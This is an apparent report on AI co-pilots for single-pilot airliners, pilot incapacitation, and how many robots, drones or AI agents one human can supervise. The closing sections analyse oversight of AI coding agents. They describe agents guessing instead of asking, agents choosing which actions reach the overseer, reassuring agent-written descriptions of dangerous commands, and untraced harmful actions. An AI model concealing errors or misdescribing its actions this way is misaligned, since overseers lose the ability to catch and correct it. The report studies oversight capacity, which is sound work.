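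The pilots' associations do not accept that the aircraft would be easy to approve. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) argues that regulators have no settled way to approve a system that keeps learning, because it may behave differently in service from how it behaved in testing. Manufacturers could address this by freezing the software before approval, but they would still have to show that their tests covered enough situations. That is difficult because a co-pilot is most valuable in situations nobody foresaw.

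ALPA also lists emergencies in which crews saved lives. In 1989 a DC-10 lost the hydraulics that moved its control surfaces, and four crew members worked out how to steer it with engine thrust; 184 people survived. After a bird strike in 2009, Chesley Sullenberger had 208 seconds before landing on the Hudson River, and he said later that his first officer had known what to do without being told. An AI co-pilot would have to provide the same kind of help, and nobody has tested one in a comparable emergency.

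Still, ALPA chose these cases for their outcomes, and they can't show how one pilot with good software would have performed. One of them arguably supports the other side. In 2001 an Air Transat aircraft leaked fuel over the Atlantic for more than an hour before both engines stopped. The crew glided to a safe landing in the Azores, but they had not at first treated the odd readings as an emergency. Comparing fuel with the plan is among the easier jobs to automate.

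### What a machine can do now

The table divides the second pilot's job by function. It follows Rutten and colleagues' distinction between predictable tasks, which software may be able to cross-check, and situations that still need a person's judgement.

| Part of the job | What machines can do | What is left for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and carrying out checklists | Show the right list and sense completed steps; prototypes also move the switches | Steps that are critical, irreversible or invisible to sensors |
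| Checking entries | Compare an entry with the flight plan or the expected state of the aircraft | Judging whether the plan itself is right |
| Proposing a diversion airport | Rank airports by weather, distance and services | Choosing, and adding facts the software lacks |
| Questioning a decision | Warn when a decision breaks a known limit | Doubts that depend on unforeseen circumstances |
| Noticing that the pilot is unwell | Detect a long absence of activity; other sensors are unreliable | Reporting a partial or gradual illness |
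| Taking control | Descend, avoid a collision and, on some small aircraft, land | Anything that needs judgement, if the pilot is able |

To catch an error such as a wrong altitude, a machine needs something to compare the pilot's input against. Experimental cockpit assistant systems in the 1990s compared the pilot's inputs with those the state of the flight called for. Harris attributes their limited success largely to the computers of the time, and thinks automated systems could take over many of the second pilot's checking and monitoring tasks.

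There is no reference value for how long to wait with a sick passenger on board. A human colleague can ask "are you sure?" without knowing the right answer. A language model could generate the same question, and might well produce a good objection. It would also produce poor ones, which the pilot would have to deal with during an emergency. None of the cockpit trials described below used a language model, so they do not show how often its objections would help.

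### Checklists that run themselves

*A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) describes a checklist, built at Delft University of Technology, that moves switches itself. The pilot presses a button to start it and can stop it at any time. It skips steps that the aircraft can't sense, and leaves to the pilot any step that normally needs both pilots' agreement, such as moving an engine start lever or a guarded switch.

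Six airline pilots used the AI system, and another six used a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist. Each pilot faced a broken generator drive shaft and a hydraulic leak. The table gives median times in seconds.

| Task | Ordinary electronic checklist | Automated checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Drive shaft: working on checklists | 729 | 501 |
| Drive shaft: deciding where to land | 475 | 233 |
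| Hydraulic leak: working on checklists | 322 | 187 |
| Hydraulic leak: deciding where to land | 329 | 158 |

The time spent on checklists fell by 31% and 42%. Linskens and colleagues report both reductions as statistically significant, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.046. Those values match one-sided tests, which test for a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. A large time saving is still plausible, because the machine needed only half a second to move a switch.

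The pilots' ratings of workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between groups, but with six pilots in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant. All the pilots with the automated list wanted more feedback about what it had done.

After the drive-shaft failure, the nearest airport offered only a type of satellite-based approach that some airlines forbid in that situation. Nine of the twelve pilots chose that airport, and none of the twelve considered whether the approach was still allowed. With the automated checklist, pilots decided in half the time but were no more likely to notice this problem.

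The experiment provides little evidence about flying alone, because the pilots took the role of pilot monitoring and did not have to fly. Linskens and colleagues also left out automation bias, which is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial that did put a lone pilot in charge. Four professional pilots had to imagine that their colleague had collapsed and that an engine's oil was overheating. The assistant worked through the engine shutdown checklist, waiting five to ten seconds before each action so that the pilot could intervene. In different runs it used a display with a countdown, a voice and moving throttle levers. The prototype ran a scripted sequence, so it fell short of the "intelligent"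 assistant the paper aims for.

The pilots liked the idea of handing over the checklist, but they felt they had to watch the computer do it. One said he could no longer act as pilot flying because he was reading the display to work out what the computer was doing. He was also afraid that it would move the wrong switch. While following the voice and the checklist, he realised how easily he could overlook something like not having armed the descent.

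A longer countdown did not solve this. One pilot found the checklist too fast to follow, while another pointed out that a long delay draws the eye to the timer "to the expense of almost everything else". The assistant's voice also competed with air traffic control. In some runs the assistant stopped partway and left the pilot to finish a checklist he had not started. The captain in the 737 study similarly came back to a half-finished checklist.

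The assistant also did things in the wrong order. The pilots wanted to set up the aircraft for flight on one engine, talk to the controller and plan a descent before shutting anything down. The assistant did not first raise the thrust of the good engine, so the aircraft drifted below its assigned altitude. One pilot said he might have chosen to leave the failing engine running. Each step of the checklist may have been correct, but a human colleague would probably have waited until the captain was ready.

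Four pilots' opinions of an early prototype can't show that assistants add work in general. Saunders and colleagues did not compare flying performance with the assistant to performance with a human colleague. In a better design, the assistant might ask for agreement before its first action and then report only the results, roughly as one of the pilots wanted.

### Help with choosing an airport

NASA has run the longest series of trials, testing a planner for diversions. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes how this work developed from the studies of separated crews. An early version of the planner gave each airport a risk rating. One user could not tell whether the tool was giving priority to weather, distance or time, so relied more on personal judgement.

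NASA then redesigned the planner around three principles. The tool must show its reasoning, the person must be able to discuss the goal with it, and the person must carry out the final action. Sliders show how much weight the planner gives each factor. If arrival time matters more than the services at the airport, the pilot moves a slider and gets a new list. The pilot can also call up a "play", a prepared plan for a particular problem. Each play lists the person's tasks and the machine's.

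Twelve airline pilots tried the planner in a flight simulator. Each flew three 15-minute scenarios with these features and three without. The pilots clearly preferred the features, but their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ with and without them. Battiste and colleagues write in their abstract that pilots reported a lower workload. This seems to refer to comments, since the ratings do not support it. An earlier test at a ground station, with four dispatchers and two pilots, found lower workload in both ratings and eye movements.

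Neither result shows that people chose better airports. Battiste and colleagues report mainly opinions and ratings, and a pilot can like a planner that sometimes gives bad advice.

### Noticing that the pilot is unwell

Incapacitation can be total, as in a heart attack, or partial, when the pilot can still do some tasks. It can also be obvious or subtle. A pilot who slumps forward is easy to notice, while one who is short of oxygen or preoccupied may answer questions and still make poor decisions. Airlines teach crews to suspect a problem if a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one message while the aircraft is well off its normal path.

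Pilots are not especially quick to notice that the other pilot is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, which Rutten, Roelen and colleagues cite, they took 90 seconds on average, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. An AI system could match that average in the cruise without being very fast. On final approach, an airliner descends about 1,000 feet in 90 seconds, so the system would need to be much quicker there than the average pilot in that study.

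No single sensor can detect every kind of incapacitation. The main candidates all have practical problems:

| Method | What it can reveal | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, from the chest, wrist, seat or a camera | A stopped heart; less reliably, stress or fatigue | Movement and talking disturb the signal; cameras need good light and a visible face |
| Eye tracking | Closed eyes, staring, changes in the pupil | Sunglasses, changing light, drooping eyelids, a turned head |
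| Electrical activity of the brain | Drowsiness, sleep, unconsciousness | Electrodes on the head; interference from electronics |
| Blood oxygen in the brain | Changes in mental activity | Slow response and long calibration |
| Use of switches and radio | A pilot who has stopped doing anything | A healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods too |

The alarm threshold is a compromise here, as it was for the gauge readings. A loose sensor or a pilot looking out of the side window can set off the alarm if the threshold is low, but Rutten and colleagues warn that if it is high, a pilot may have been asleep or dead for several minutes before the system raises the alarm.

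Some aircraft already monitor pilot activity. Boeing's system displays a message if the pilots have not touched certain controls for a set time, but it does not operate below 20,000 feet, in a climb or when the flaps are out. Airbus worked on a similar device in the early 2000s. A study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that the pilots' inputs alone were not enough to judge fatigue, and that the device might also need to track their eyes.

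Trains use a simpler method, a switch or pedal that the driver must keep operating. With practice, drivers can do this while barely awake. In the 2003 Waterfall accident in Australia, the pedal stayed down even though the driver was incapacitated. A cockpit version could require the pilot to answer a question now and then, which would be harder to do half asleep but would interrupt the pilot more. European data protection law may restrict medical monitoring, and pilots may refuse it.

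### How rare is incapacitation?

Published rates of medical incapacitation differ by a factor of ten. The 2024 report by Rutten and colleagues gives a rate of up to 0.45 per million flight hours in its body, but 0.45 per *ten* million in its conclusion. The 2025 review of single-pilot operations also gives the lower figure.

*In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) reports 39 incapacitations and 11 milder impairments from 1993 to 1998, or 0.058 events per 100,000 flight hours. The 39 incapacitations alone come to 0.045 per 100,000 hours, the figure that Evans and Radcliffe (2012) also quote. That is 0.45 per million hours, or one in about 2.2 million, so "about one in a million" is the right order of magnitude and "per ten million" is a mistake.

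The flight hours behind the incapacitation rate were presumably flown with at least two pilots on board, so the rate for one pilot would be about half, or one in 4.4 million hours. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is one in 2.2 million flights. ALPA's figures for 2022 show seven fatal accidents in 31 million flights, or one in 4.4 million. So if no person or system could take over, incapacitation alone might cause fatal accidents at twice the present rate from all causes. Australian data also support this concern. ATSB, the country's transport safety bureau, found 98 cases of incapacitation between 1975 and 2006, and all ten that ended in a fatal accident involved a single pilot.

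Incapacitation is so rare that even a reliable detector would give mostly false alarms. A detector that gives one false alarm in 10,000 hours, more than a year of continuous flying, would still produce about 440 false alarms for every real incapacitation at the single-pilot rate. Crews would soon assume that any alarm was false, and a system that took control each time might cause more accidents than it prevented.

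Milder problems are far more common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about once every 435 flight hours, and taking over from a totally incapacitated one about once every 10,000, which is more than 200 times the American rate. The true rate is uncertain because the survey did not define its terms, some pilots probably counted a sleeping colleague, and a few very high answers can raise an average. But medical records clearly omit much of what a second pilot deals with.

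How reliable a detector must be depends on which incapacitations count and how serious it would be to miss one. Rutten and colleagues classify a missed incapacitation during eMCO as a "major" failure, which may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Total incapacitation is already rarer than that, so a detector that never worked would technically meet the limit. If subtle incapacitations also count, at the rate pilots reported, the detector could miss only about one in 230. For a pilot alone on board, a missed collapse near the ground could be catastrophic, and the rules for catastrophic failures are much stricter.

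### Taking over from the pilot

Once the pilot is known to be unable to fly, existing automation can do parts of the job. Airbus, Dassault and Garmin offer systems that can start an emergency descent when the cabin loses pressure, which matters because a person above 35,000 feet has only about 15 seconds of useful consciousness after pressure is suddenly lost. Some Airbus aircraft can also follow a collision-avoidance instruction automatically. On certain small aircraft, Garmin's Autoland picks an airport, flies there and lands, either after a passenger presses a button or when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft.

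An airliner would need more capable automation. During extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), the aircraft might only have to stay safe until the resting pilot returned and could think clearly, but many current autopilots disconnect after a failure and could not do even that. If an engine caught fire, the aircraft would have to shut down the correct engine by itself. Crews normally cross-check this action because shutting down the wrong engine could be disastrous.

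### When the assistant is wrong

Older laboratory work tested what people do when an automated assistant gives bad advice, which none of these trials set out to do. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to mention, and were worse at monitoring than participants without it. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and instruments they knew to be accurate.

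The participants were students, but Mosier and colleagues had found both kinds of error among airline pilots a year earlier. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. A lone pilot might feel more accountable than one of two, but would also have less time to check.

How long the pilot has to catch an AI system's error depends on the function. The pilot has some minutes to notice that the planner has ranked a closed airport first, but only ten seconds to stop an assistant that has begun a ten-second countdown to shutting down the wrong engine. The Delft design avoids the second case by leaving such steps to the pilot, so it provides the least help with the steps where a second opinion would be most useful.

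An AI co-pilot monitors the pilot for errors and illness, while the pilot monitors it for errors and failures. Monitoring the AI takes up some of the pilot's attention, and the AI's monitoring of the pilot produces false alarms. Both checks are less useful if the pilot and the AI rely on the same faulty data, or if each treats the other's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The hardest case is when the pilot and the assistant disagree. If the pilot ignores two warnings and keeps descending, the pilot may be short of oxygen, or may have seen smoke that no sensor has detected. The assistant could ask why, as a human colleague would, but a confused pilot may still answer fluently, and a pilot who is thinking clearly may be too busy to answer.

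### Who has the last word

Designers have mostly given final authority to the pilot. In NASA's model, a pilot can delegate tasks, but only a person executes the final action. The pilots who advised Saunders and colleagues thought an engine's master switch was too important to leave to the assistant alone. Harris also gives the pilot final authority, but allows a system to make an emergency manoeuvre when the pilot is incapacitated or can't respond in time.

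Under EASA's guidance, an assistant should similarly work with pilots and not replace them, and pilots must be able to understand and control it. The guidance also allows systems to act unprompted, provided their actions fit the pilot's intentions and they can explain those actions. This summary of the guidance comes from Saunders and colleagues, in the European research project HAIKU. The agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning leaves the person full authority when an AI advises or carries out directed tasks, and partial authority when the AI makes some decisions under supervision.

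EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, but the operating rules still require two pilots, and no AI system has a first officer's authority to take over from a captain. A rule that the assistant act "in line with what the pilot intends" is workable while the pilot is well, but it doesn't cover what the assistant should do when it has reason to believe the pilot is unwell. A single-pilot airliner would need a rule for that case before its first flight.

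## How many systems one person can supervise

An airline that replaces the second pilot with an operator on the ground saves money only if each operator can look after several flights. Robotics researchers faced the same problem and derived a simple formula for the maximum number of robots one person can run. The formula can also be applied to a person overseeing AI agents, though its assumptions are harder to defend there.

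### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise before some have to wait. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

One of their examples is a robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops. Suppose it runs for eight minutes on average and a person needs two minutes to redirect it. The robot then takes up two minutes in every ten, or a fifth of the person's time, so one person can serve five such robots. In general, each machine takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

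Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

While one robot runs for eight minutes, the person has time to redirect four others. The "+ 1" is the robot that is running.

A longer neglect time raises fan-out but does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next tree, so one person can run more of them, but each gets less done. A smarter robot may run for longer but need instructions that take much longer to write.

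Interaction time also includes the time a person takes to choose which robot to help, find out what situation it is in, and decide what it should do before giving the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich thought that finding out the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Software can choose the robot for the person, but it may choose badly. For example, software that always shows a security guard the camera with the most movement will show trees on a windy night.

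### Machines that wait unnoticed

The formula assumes that the person is free whenever a machine needs help and notices the need at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a waiting time (WT) for the cases when this is not so:

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits two minutes for attention, fan-out drops from five to three.

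Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people, most of them cadets or military officers, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, but participants had to change the plans when targets or threats changed, which happened 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Participants took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a drone. A drone waited an average of 35 seconds while the participant finished with another one, and 264 seconds when the participant had not realised that it needed attention.

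Including these waits lowered the estimated capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop, 36%, was with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Participants using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed their attention.

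Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also inferred from inactivity that a participant had missed a problem, which would include someone who was thinking it over. The waits apply to four drones. They would probably be shorter with two and longer with ten, so nobody can use them in the formula to calculate capacity for a different number of drones. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

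Later work has also found the simple formula's estimates too high. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that the two most common models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further the number of robots a person handles falls below what the robots would allow.

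*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* concludes the opposite, that the largest workable team is never smaller than fan-out. But that result comes from mathematics and simulation, where a person can serve the robots in a nearly ideal order, so it shows what good scheduling could achieve. Perkins and colleagues, by contrast, tested their model in a study of how people and robots perform together.

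Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) concluded in their literature review, *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, that each extra vehicle adds less to what the team achieves, and that past some point another vehicle appears to reduce the total.

### How busy a supervisor can be

A supervisor running as many robots as fan-out allows is busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once utilisation, the share of time a person is busy with tasks, passed 70%. At that limit, one person could run three of the robots in the example rather than five.

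In one simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight. Each was in charge of 8, 12 or 16 missiles and had other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about the situation. Earlier studies of air traffic controllers found a similar drop in performance when the number of aircraft rose from about 11 to 17.

Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found a related effect among 74 people supervising a mix of unmanned vehicles. The busier people were, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in attention. Simulations that included this relationship matched the data better than those that left it out.

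The 70% figure is a rule of thumb. The experiment tested only three group sizes, so it can show that performance drops somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles, but not exactly where, and the threshold may differ for other work. In another experiment with unmanned vehicles, operators who had little to do spent most of their time distracted, so a low load also causes problems.

### Ground operators for single-pilot flights

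NASA's concept for single-pilot airliners builds on the work of airline dispatchers. A dispatcher in the United States looks after about 20 flights, according to *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO* by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues. A significant part of the work comes before departure, when the dispatcher plans the route and fuel with the captain. After that, the dispatcher follows the flight, passes on information and helps when something goes wrong.

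Under the concept, ground operators would also do short piloting tasks for many aircraft in turn, such as reading a checklist aloud or working out how much fuel an aircraft will burn during a delay. If an aircraft had a serious problem or its pilot collapsed, one operator would work only with that aircraft and could change its route or send commands to its autopilot.

NASA considered two ways to organise ground support for single-pilot airliners. A "hybrid" operator is trained as both a dispatcher and a pilot, so they keep a flight that gets into trouble and hand their other flights to colleagues. In a "specialist" unit, most staff only follow flights and do short tasks. They pass a flight in trouble to a ground pilot, who may not have followed it before. The specialist unit needs fewer people with pilot training.

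Both work only if few flights need help at once. Suppose five hybrid operators have 20 flights each. If one flight needs dedicated help, its operator handles only that flight, and the other four operators take over the remaining 19 and have about 25 each. If a storm closes an airport and four flights under different operators need dedicated help, the fifth operator has the other 96.

The concept also includes "harbor pilots", who know one busy area well and join each captain by data link for the departure or the arrival. These are the busiest parts of a flight, but covering them would take many people. If a harbor pilot spent half an hour at each end of a two-hour flight, half the aircraft in the air would need one at any moment. An airline with 100 aircraft flying would then need about 50 harbor pilots, half as many as the 100 first officers it had removed.

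Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a similar division, with ground operators shared between aircraft during the cruise and a dedicated operator for take-off and landing. *The Ground Station Operator in Single Pilot Operations* (Martins, Lieb and Friedrich, 2022) lists who would take over each task from the pilot monitoring. The shared operator would follow the weather and the aircraft's systems but would not talk to air traffic control, monitor the pilot's mental state or judge the pilot's actions. Software would compare the aircraft's altitude with the controller's instruction.

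An operator with those duties would probably not notice that a pilot had misheard an instruction or chosen a poor airport to divert to. So during the cruise, the shared operator would provide much of the second pilot's help but little of the cross-checking. A dedicated operator would monitor the pilot's judgement only near the ground.

### Taking over a flight without having followed it

In the A350 study, the captain had been away for less than an hour when the other pilot called for help, but a specialist on the ground may know nothing about the flight. In *Pilot Situation Awareness and Its Implications for Single Pilot Operations*, NASA tested whether this lack of knowledge matters, using 35 commercial pilots at a ground station.

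Each pilot handled six scenarios, two in each of three conditions. In the specialist condition, the pilot joined a troubled flight they had not seen before. In the other two, the pilot first received a briefing on ten aircraft and answered calls from three of them. In a fourth call, an aircraft then requested dedicated help. These two conditions differed in whether that aircraft had already called about something minor. The problems included a failed hydraulic pump, a very sick passenger and bad weather at the destination, and every flight had to divert.

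The ground station showed the aircraft's instruments, its route, the weather and a ranked list of emergency airports. It also had the touch panel and shared charts that NASA had developed for separated crews. Every few minutes, the researchers asked the pilots a question about the situation or their workload.

Following the flight beforehand made no significant difference to how many questions about the situation pilots answered correctly, or to how they rated their workload while helping. Pilots who had not followed the flight answered slightly faster, in 5.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for those who had been following the aircraft but had not heard from it. They also rated the specialist arrangement slightly safer. Some pilots who had been handling several aircraft were unsure which one had reported which problem and missed having a proper handover of the others.

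The researchers concluded that a good display can make up for not having followed the flight. That is plausible for these scenarios, since knowing the original arrival time helps little once the flight has to divert. But the published results are mostly ratings and answers to questions, and they do not show whether pilots chose better airports or made fewer errors. A lack of significant differences also does not prove that the conditions were equally good.

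The study also left out the hardest parts of the job. All the problems arose en route, so it did not test an aborted landing or take-off, where even a short delay may be too long. As soon as one aircraft needed dedicated help, the study assigned the other nine to imaginary colleagues, so nobody had to take on the extra work. Participants also always received a call when an aircraft needed them, so they could not fail to notice, which caused the longest delays in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

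NASA planned a further study for early 2016 on software that would monitor aircraft systems and flight paths so that one operator could oversee many flights. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* (Ho, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes an automated teammate for the same purpose. If an airport closes, the operator starts a prepared plan. The software then works out diversions for the affected aircraft and can send them new routes when it is safe.

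This would help most when many flights need the same kind of help at once, as in the storm example, where the hybrid operators would run out of time. But the evidence is thin. Battiste and colleagues found a lower workload in a small ground-station test, which does not show how many flights one person could safely follow.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxi fleets already operate with far fewer remote assistants than cars. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, stated in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

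The ratio is lower if we count only moving cars. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, an average of 24,000 miles every hour. If their average speed was 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 cars were moving at once, or 17 for each agent. Even if the agents were never idle, they could attend to each car for only about 6% of its driving time, so they can't be driving the cars remotely.

Waymo states that its remote agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. The company therefore rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight throughout. When a car's software is uncertain, it requests advice from an agent, which it may accept or reject. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialised team in the United States can move a stopped car.

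Other operators have had far fewer cars per remote worker. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three cars, but have since relaxed the rule. Waymo has about 14 times as many cars per agent, but a safety operator may have quite different duties from a Waymo agent, so the gap does not measure how much the cars differ in capability.

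To compare them properly, we would need to know how often cars send requests for help and how long each one takes to answer. Seven companies refused to give the US Senate the first figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The senator, who wants strict regulation, accuses the companies of hiding how autonomous their cars are. They may have commercial reasons for keeping the figure secret, but without it nobody outside the companies can calculate their fan-out.

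The cars have an advantage over airliners because they are usually designed to pull over and stop if they lose contact with their helper. But a helper who answers promptly can still be wrong. Senator Markey's office describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

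In that case the car at least requested help. If a car's software misreads a road sign with high confidence, it sends no request, and an agent who only responds to requests will not find out until something else goes wrong. Waymo can run 43 cars per agent because it relies on its software, not the agent, to detect mistakes.

### A budget for answering an AI agent's requests

An overseer of AI agents can likewise answer their requests, check their work, or do some of both. The calculations below use invented figures to illustrate how much work each option involves.

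Suppose an AI agent works for 10 minutes, then stops to ask a question that takes the overseer 1.5 minutes to answer. The formula gives 10/1.5 + 1 = 7.7, so one overseer could supervise seven agents. Each agent takes up 1.5 minutes in every 11.5, or 13% of the overseer's time. To stay below 70% of their time, the overseer could supervise at most five.

These numbers are sensitive to how long the overseer takes to recall what an agent was doing. If that adds a minute, each answer takes 2.5 minutes. The formula then gives five agents, and the 70% limit gives three.

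The formula also assumes that requests never coincide. If seven agents asked in strict rotation, none would have to wait. The table shows what happens if the working times and answer times vary at random around the same averages, and the overseer answers requests in the order they arrive. (The calculation is a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times.)

| Agents | Requests that find the overseer busy | Average wait before the overseer starts on a request | Agents working at any moment |
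|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 0.4 minutes | 2.5 |
| 5 | 49% | 1.1 minutes | 4.0 |
| 7 | 69% | 2.1 minutes | 5.1 |

With seven agents, more than two-thirds of requests have to wait, and about five agents are working at any moment, compared with six in strict rotation. The overseer is busy 77% of the time, compared with 91% in strict rotation, because waiting agents make no new requests. So a moderate workload does not mean that the agents are getting help promptly.

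Such waits matter little if an agent can stop safely, as it usually can when editing a copy of a program, but they matter more if it has stopped halfway through changing a live system.

Real requests would also vary much more in difficulty. Suppose nine answers in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes 10.5 minutes. The average is still 1.5 minutes, so the formula still gives seven agents. But if each agent works for exactly 10 minutes between questions, all the others will have stopped to wait for an answer by the time the overseer finishes a hard one. As they stop, the overseer will be tempted to hurry, probably on the question that most needs care.

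Several agents may also ask for help for the same reason. If a shared test server fails, all seven may ask about it at once. If the overseer answers them one by one, at 1.5 minutes each, the last agent will wait nine minutes for its turn. One reply might be enough for all of them, but older fan-out models leave out this possibility. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) criticises those models for assuming that a person deals with one machine at a time. A shared reply saves time only if the agents have the same problem, which the overseer has to check first.

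### A budget for checking what an agent does

The most doubtful assumption is that an agent asks for help when it needs it. If a new version of the agent works for 30 minutes between questions instead of 10, the formula gives 21 agents per overseer. That is an improvement if the agent has become more capable, but it may only have started guessing where it used to ask. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because it counts only the problems that an agent reports.

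The overseer has to look at the work to find the others. Suppose an agent takes 120 actions an hour, such as editing a file or running a command, and the overseer needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes 40 minutes of every hour, a load of 67%. One agent is then about the limit, since two would need 80 minutes of checking an hour.

An overseer who both answers requests and checks actions must split their time between these tasks. The next table combines the two examples, with the agents again making requests every 10 minutes. In it, the overseer is busy for at most 42 minutes an hour (70%) and gives requests priority over checks.

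| Agents | Minutes an hour spent answering | Minutes left for checking | Share of actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34 | 85% |
| 2 | 16 | 26 | 33% |
| 3 | 23 | 19 | 15% |
| 5 | 39 | 3 | 1% |

A person overseeing five agents can answer all their questions while checking only about nine of the 600 actions the agents take each hour. This may look like good supervision to an outsider because every question gets a reply.

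Twenty seconds is also a guess. It may be more than needed to check a command that lists files and far too little for a long piece of code. A faster agent makes the problem worse, because it takes more actions an hour while the overseer reads at the same speed.

The overseer can save time by checking only the actions that could do serious harm. If those are one in ten, checking them takes four minutes an hour for each agent, so one overseer could handle three agents, including their requests, within the 42 minutes. But someone has to decide beforehand which actions to check. If the agent decides, it won't send the overseer any action that it wrongly considers harmless. A fixed rule, such as checking every deletion and every payment, avoids relying on the agent's judgement but covers only the dangers that its author thought of.

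## What people do when they supervise AI agents

The budgets for answering and checking used invented figures, but AI companies and researchers have begun to publish measurements of what overseers do. Most of these measurements concern programming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions its customers' agents took. The typical overseer in these measurements is therefore a programmer who gave the agent a task and will use the result.

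### What the overseer sees, and for how long

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a billing program. The agent may stop and ask for permission before running a command. The programmer can also watch a log of the agent's steps and interrupt, answer its questions about what the fix should do, or come back later and review the finished code. Other agents may be working on other tasks at the same time.

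An AI agent's request for permission may contain very little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products show only a prompt to allow the action. Most show the command on a single line, but a non-programmer usually can't judge it. A few add an explanation of the risk. Products show more when an agent proposes a whole plan or a file edit, which comes with a preview of the changed lines.

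Even a programmer may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The agent may also write the description shown beside the command, so a dangerous command can come with a reassuring description. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends that the harness, the software that connects an AI model to its tools, show its own warning first. Four of the five harnesses tested for that guide wait indefinitely for the user to answer.

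| Form of oversight | What the overseer sees | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | One proposed command or edit, often without its effects | Usually unlimited |
| Watching the log | Each step as the agent takes it | Until the next harmful step, perhaps seconds |
| Answering questions | The problem as the agent describes it | As long as the agent waits |
| Reviewing finished work | The result, a summary and often the full log | Until someone relies on the result |
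| Supervising several agents | Parts of the above, for one agent at a time | Different for each agent |

Reviewing the finished work gives the overseer the most time, but by then the agent has already acted. It can delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the finished code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for this reason that people have to supervise agents while they work. That is true of harmful actions, but a mistake in the code can often wait for the review.

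### How users supervise deployed agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025.

Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. The company attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

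That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users caught. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but asking helps only with problems the agent has detected.

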